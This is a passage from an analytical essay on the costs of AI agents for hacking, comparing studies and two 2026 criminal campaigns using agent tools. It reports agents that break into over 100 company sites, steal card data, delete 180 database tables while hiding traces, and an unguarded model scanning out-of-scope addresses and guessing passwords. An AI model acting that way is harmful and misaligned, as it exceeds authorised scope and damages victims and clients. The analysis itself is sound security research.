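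The study reports a human's time in only one case, and there the human did better than the agent. While investigating a real security incident, the agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing. It had started with three web directories from an earlier scan and kept trying variations on them. A human investigator then ran a much broader scan and found the exposed system in about five minutes, which is roughly $4 of labour at $50 an hour. Having watched the agent fail may have helped the investigator.

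### Two tests on a practice network

Many company networks use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts and permissions. Security trainers have built a deliberately vulnerable version called Game of Active Directory, and two studies about a year and a half apart also tested agents on it.

Happe and Cito ran an agent built on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o six times, for two hours each time. It took over at least one account in every run, although 36% of its commands were invalid. They put the average cost of a compromised account at $17.47.

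That figure averages the six runs' costs per account, so a run that compromised one account counts as much as a run that compromised three. Dividing the total cost of $139 by all 11 compromised accounts gives $12.63 per account. But only five of the 11 were different accounts, and dividing by five gives about $28.

Happe and Cito say the $17.47 compares well with the cost of a human tester, whose average pay they give as $53.09 an hour. But they neither measured nor estimated how long a human would need per account. At that wage, $17.47 buys about 20 minutes of work, so the agent is cheaper only if a professional would take longer, which is plausible but untested.

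By October 2026, agents could do much more on the same network. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) tested models inside NeuroSploit, an open-source program that assigns specialised agents to each type of attack and checks their claims. With Claude Opus 4.8, NeuroSploit took over all three parts of the network in 134 minutes and confirmed 31 findings for $112.40, or $3.63 each. Two older Opus models cost $2.68 and $3.09 per finding.

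The first study counted compromised accounts, while the second counted every confirmed weakness and started the agent with a working login, so the fall from $17.47 to about $3 doesn't mean that the same result became six times cheaper. The average cost of a whole run rose from $23 to $112 with Opus 4.8, which also achieved far more.

In the second study, dos Santos assumes that a junior tester billing $150 an hour would need 8 to 16 hours, for a total of $1,200 to $2,400. That is 11 to 21 times the cost of the Opus 4.8 run. At the UIUC wage of $50 an hour, the same hours would cost $400 to $800, and the ratio would fall to between four and seven. Dos Santos calls the comparison "illustrative rather than definitive" and notes that a network full of planted flaws makes the agent look better than a real network would.

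### What clients and criminals pay for

A complete penetration test costs $10,000 to $20,000 on average, according to *Shell or Nothing* (2025). Exploits are only part of that job. The tester and the client first agree which systems are in scope and what kind of test to run. Happe and Cito describe a range from noisy scans that list as many flaws as possible to secret campaigns with a single goal. At the end, the tester gives the client a report, which the client uses to fix the problems. Free exploits would reduce the bill only by the share of hours spent on exploitation, and none of these studies measures that share.

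The cost per exploit also leaves out the value of judgement during the test. When dos Santos ran Opus 4.8 without NeuroSploit's safeguards, it scanned three address ranges outside the agreed scope and guessed passwords often enough to have locked real users out of their accounts. NeuroSploit prevents such mistakes, which a client would pay to avoid, and writes specific advice on repairs, so software can take over some of this work. But dos Santos still counts judgement, communication and guidance on repairs among what a human tester adds.

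Criminals don't need a report or an agreed scope, and they don't have to protect the target from damage. A skilled attacker in a country with low salaries could cost much less than $50 an hour, while one who could earn a good legal income might demand more to risk prison. Some attackers may work for a share of the proceeds, so a failed attack would cost the organiser little in wages.

By the UIUC time estimates, a human is cheaper than the 2024 agent at wages below about $17.60 an hour for one-day flaws and $16.30 for zero-days. Newer agents have lowered that threshold for easy targets. If an exploit costs $1 in tokens and would take a person half an hour, the person is cheaper only at wages below $2 an hour.

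## Whether cheap exploits make attacks scalable

One person can attack only a few systems at a time, however little they earn. An attacker would need months to recruit a hundred skilled people but can start a hundred copies of an agent in an afternoon. If agents do the work, money rather than staff limits the number of attacks. Attackers might then spend a few dollars on tokens to attack targets that never justified a day of an expert's time, such as a small online shop.

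Kang had made a similar economic argument before his group studied hacking. In *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (2023), he and his co-authors got commercial models to write scams and hate speech despite the vendors' safeguards, and estimated that this probably cost less than human effort alone. The 2024 papers applied the same reasoning to break-ins, and the one-day paper added that agents, unlike human labour, are trivial to scale.

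Heelan went further in January 2026, after his agents had written exploits for a previously unknown flaw. He expects that "token throughput over time" will soon limit what a state or criminal group can do more than the number of hackers it employs. He admits that this is uncertain, but thinks it is better to prepare for it and be wrong than to be caught unprepared. In his experiments, the agents kept solving harder tasks when given more tokens, and his budget ran out before he reached the limit of what the models could do.

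A scam email is ready to send once the model has written it, but an agent trying to break into a website can use up its whole budget and get nothing. The success rate of break-ins therefore matters as much as the price of each attempt.

### When an attack pays

On average, an attack makes money when

chance of success per target × value of a success > AI cost per target + all other costs per target

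An attack is profitable on average only if a successful exploit is worth more than the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. If the attacker has no other costs, this threshold is the cost per exploit in the UIUC papers. In the website study it was $9.81, so any site worth more than that to an attacker would be a profitable target if real sites were as easy to break into as the 15 test sites.

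Attacks were not scalable when Fang and colleagues tested about 50 live websites. They found only one flaw, which was harmless, so a thief would probably have lost the roughly $210 spent on tokens.

One success in 50 is also very weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 0.05% to 11%, so the break-even value could be between about $40 and $8,000.

### The Cairn campaign

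Much better evidence became available in October 2026. Cairn is an open-source program that coordinates several AI agents working towards a goal. Its author says it was not meant for hacking. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found more than 20 Cairn control panels that apparently malicious operators had left open on the internet, and could read the targets and results in them. The largest group described in Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) consists of 14 panels with instructions in Chinese and more than 1,100 attack projects.

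One hacker's AI agents tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks and broke into those of more than 100 companies, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. If failed attempts took as long, about 55 attacks were running at any moment, far more than one person could carry out by hand. The original report, Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), identified victims through an independent review of the activity, including the manufacturers Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins.

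Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per successful break-in. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) explains that the $50 comes from dividing NorForge's figure for the average cost of a project, about $5 including failed and interrupted ones, by a success rate of about 10%. This is the UIUC formula, with failures properly included, but both inputs are estimates. NorForge could not see how many tokens the agents used, and Antipov's *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (2026) notes that the researchers had no confirmed bills.

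The number of successes is also uncertain, because the panels record what the agents reported and different groups defined a finished job differently. NorForge confirmed some break-ins directly, including one on the site of a large parts supplier, where it found a working web shell, a hidden page through which an outsider could upload files to the server. SharkNinja also confirmed a break-in. But if only half of the reported successes were real, each real one cost $100.

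A month earlier, the security company Gambit had used an attacker's server it recovered to describe a similar campaign. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) counts 105 attack projects in six days in September and at least 27 companies compromised "to varying degrees". The attacker used Cairn and two other open-source programs.

It is unclear what the $25 covers. Sela's article gives it as both the cost per target and the cost per compromised retailer, while Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, gives it as the cost per scan. If the figure is per target, each compromised company cost about $97. If it is per compromised company, each target cost about $6, close to NorForge's estimate for the Cairn campaign.

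The table shows how much a success would have to be worth in each case, first with no other costs and then with $10 of other costs per target, which is 12 minutes' work at $50 an hour.

| Case | Success rate | AI cost per target | Break-even value, AI cost only | Break-even value with $10 of other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, live websites | 2% | $4.19 (assumed) | $210 | $710 |
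| Cairn campaign | 8% | $4.17 | $50 | $170 |
| Sela, if $25 is per target | 26% | $25 | $97 | $136 |
| Sela, if $25 is per compromised company | 26% | $6.43 | $25 | $64 |

The 2024 test and the Cairn campaign cost almost the same per target, about $4. In 2024 that paid for a GPT-4 run of at most ten minutes on the test sites. In 2026 it often paid for many hours of work, apparently by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, running inside Anthropic's Claude Code. The success rates are harder to compare, because the two attackers chose different sites, and Fang's group counted flaws while NorForge counted break-ins.

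### What a break-in is worth

Nobody has shown that the Cairn campaign made a profit. Fagerland thinks the operator wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems in order to make money from it later. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took. SharkNinja said the compromised site held only product support information, and access to a site like that may well be worth less than $50.

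The Gambit campaign had been running against hundreds of retailers since July. Sela reports that it stole at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records from two companies and put card-stealing scripts on the websites of five. If the attacker spent $25 on tokens for each of 500 targets, the total was $12,500, or about two cents per stolen card. The attacker would have recovered that cost even if the cards sold for very little.

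Most of the known value came from two victims, though, so an attacker who tries only a handful of sites could easily miss the few that cover the cost of the others. Cheap attempts let the attacker try enough sites to find the valuable ones.

The campaigns are weaker evidence that small targets have become worth attacking. The Cairn operator had an automated supply of targets, and a typical task described them as real shopping sites with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, where software had checked that customers could place orders. An attacker with a limited token budget will start with the sites that have the highest expected return per dollar. Even if a tiny shop is above the break-even value, attackers will target it only if they have money left over or have run out of better targets.

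### Work that an attacker can reuse

AI helps more with some kinds of large-scale attack than others. Once somebody has an exploit for a widely used program, copying it costs almost nothing, whoever wrote it, so criminals could already attack such programs at scale before agents existed. Anthropic's agents built Windows exploits for about $2,000 each. If a human expert would charge $20,000, using an agent would save about $18,000 in an attack on a single machine, but only about $1.80 per machine in an attack on 10,000.

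The saving matters more when each target needs its own attack. Large companies' websites often combine custom code, old servers and forgotten control panels, so an exploit for one may not work on the next. In one Cairn attack, the agents found no weakness in a company's main application. They searched old records of its infrastructure, found a separate control panel and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could run commands on the server. A simple scanner would be unlikely to do this, and paying an expert to do it on 1,200 sites would be very expensive.

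Agents could also make exploits cheap enough to be worth writing for products without millions of users. Heelan was almost certain that an agent built on the models he tested could produce working exploits for many home routers and internet-connected cameras with less than a week of work, but he had not tried it.

### Offline search and live networks

Heelan sets two conditions for turning tokens into results without adding staff. The agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, and it must have a fast, accurate way to check whether it has found one. Writing exploits meets both conditions. The agent can also do all its searching offline, on its own copy of the software, and use the result later.

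Breaking into a live network, moving between machines, keeping access and stealing data all lack that property. One wrong move can alert the defenders, who may throw the agent out and perhaps uncover the whole operation. Extra tokens are of little use to an attacker who has lost the only way in. Heelan therefore thought his experiments were less informative about this kind of work.

He suggested watching whether companies manage to sell agents that do site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Like attackers inside a network, site reliability engineers work on live systems where one bad command can delete a database. If agents can do this job, similar agents can probably work inside a victim's network. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated the job.

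The autumn campaigns suggest that his limit matters less to some attackers than to others. The Cairn agents attacked live websites, but a mistake on one site cost the operator about $4 and left more than a thousand others to try. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry can't spread the risk this way. Some Cairn projects ran for more than five days, according to Antipov, so the owners of those sites either did not notice them or failed to stop them.

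There is less evidence about what agents can do after they break in. In the Gambit campaign they stole card numbers and installed scripts, so they could complete at least some thefts. They also made the kind of mistake Heelan had in mind. At one company, an agent trying to remove its traces deleted 180 database tables, including backups. This probably put the shop out of business for a while, which would have stopped the thief from collecting more card numbers there.

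Running everything from one place created another risk for the attackers. The Cairn operator left the panels open, which exposed more than 1,100 projects and led NorForge and Reuters to begin notifying victims. One person's carelessness would not expose a hundred hackers working separately. Researchers know about these two campaigns because the attackers secured their own systems badly. More careful attackers may do better, and campaigns that broke into nothing rarely make the news.

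### Where people are still the limit

Other costs per target matter a lot when most attempts fail. At the Cairn success rate of about 8%, every extra dollar per target adds $12 to the cost of a success. Spending an hour of an expert's time on each site, at $50 an hour, would add $600, or 12 times the AI cost. The operator avoided this by selecting targets automatically and using very short instructions. An attack that needs a person to prepare every target, for example by studying its employees, would still depend on staff.

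Each successful break-in brings further costs. Suppose a person needs ten hours to turn each one into money, by sorting the data, finding a buyer or negotiating a ransom. At $50 an hour, that labor costs $500 per success, ten times the estimated token cost. A hundred break-ins would take 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work. Halving the token price again would hardly change this attacker's profits, and the number of break-ins that made money would depend on how many people were available to do this work. Agents may take over some of it too, as the card thefts suggest.

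Returns should also fall as a campaign grows. Attackers who start with the most promising sites are left with worse ones, and a second pass over the same 1,200 sites would probably find fewer ways in. A large supply of stolen cards may also lower their price. The $50 is an average over about the first three weeks of one campaign, and the next hundred break-ins could cost more each.

### What defenders gain

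Defenders can buy the same cheap tokens. A shop owner could in principle run an agent like those in the Cairn campaign against the shop's own website for about $5. That is a tiny fraction of the price of a complete penetration test, though the test includes much more. Rohlf had doubts about the 2024 studies, but he expected defenders to gain more from AI than attackers.

There are good reasons to think he could be right. A defender has the source code and valid logins and doesn't need to hide. Most importantly, a defender can test a copy of the system, which turns Heelan's live problem into an offline one, so the agent can make any number of mistakes without losing access. Defenders should also be willing to spend more per site, because a break-in can cost the victim far more than it earns the attacker, as with the deleted database tables, which were worth nothing to the attacker.

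Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and cheaper tokens don't automatically speed up the fix. A patch for shared software can protect every user who installs it. Anthropic's agents built their Windows exploits from material available on the day of the patch, so a company that takes a month to update gives attackers a month to use such exploits. A company must write its own fix for a flaw in its own website. Small shops have the most to gain from a $5 test, but many have nobody who could run it or act on the results.

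Checking the reports also takes time, an expense that attackers mostly avoid. If each of the 11 findings from the cheaper version of ARTEMIS took an hour to check at $50 an hour, checking them all would cost $550, almost twice as much as the agent.

In a July 2026 study, success on offensive tasks kept rising as the researchers spent more, while the strongest models came close to their ceiling on defensive tasks within about 20 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command). Additional spending therefore helped attackers more than defenders on these tasks. An attacker with a large budget has a reason to use all of it, but a defender may have to improve the tools or the process to get better results.

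The finding does not show that attackers have an overall advantage. An early ceiling on defensive performance is good news if it is high, because defence is then cheap, but bad news if it is low, and the shape of the curve doesn't show which is the case. Offensive and defensive tasks may also differ in difficulty and scoring, so an extra ten percentage points on one may not be worth as much as ten on the other.

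The label "offensive" can also mislead, because a company may attack a copy of its own website in order to defend it. Like a criminal, the company will find more flaws the more it spends. Whether that makes the website safer depends on how many of them it can fix before someone else finds them.
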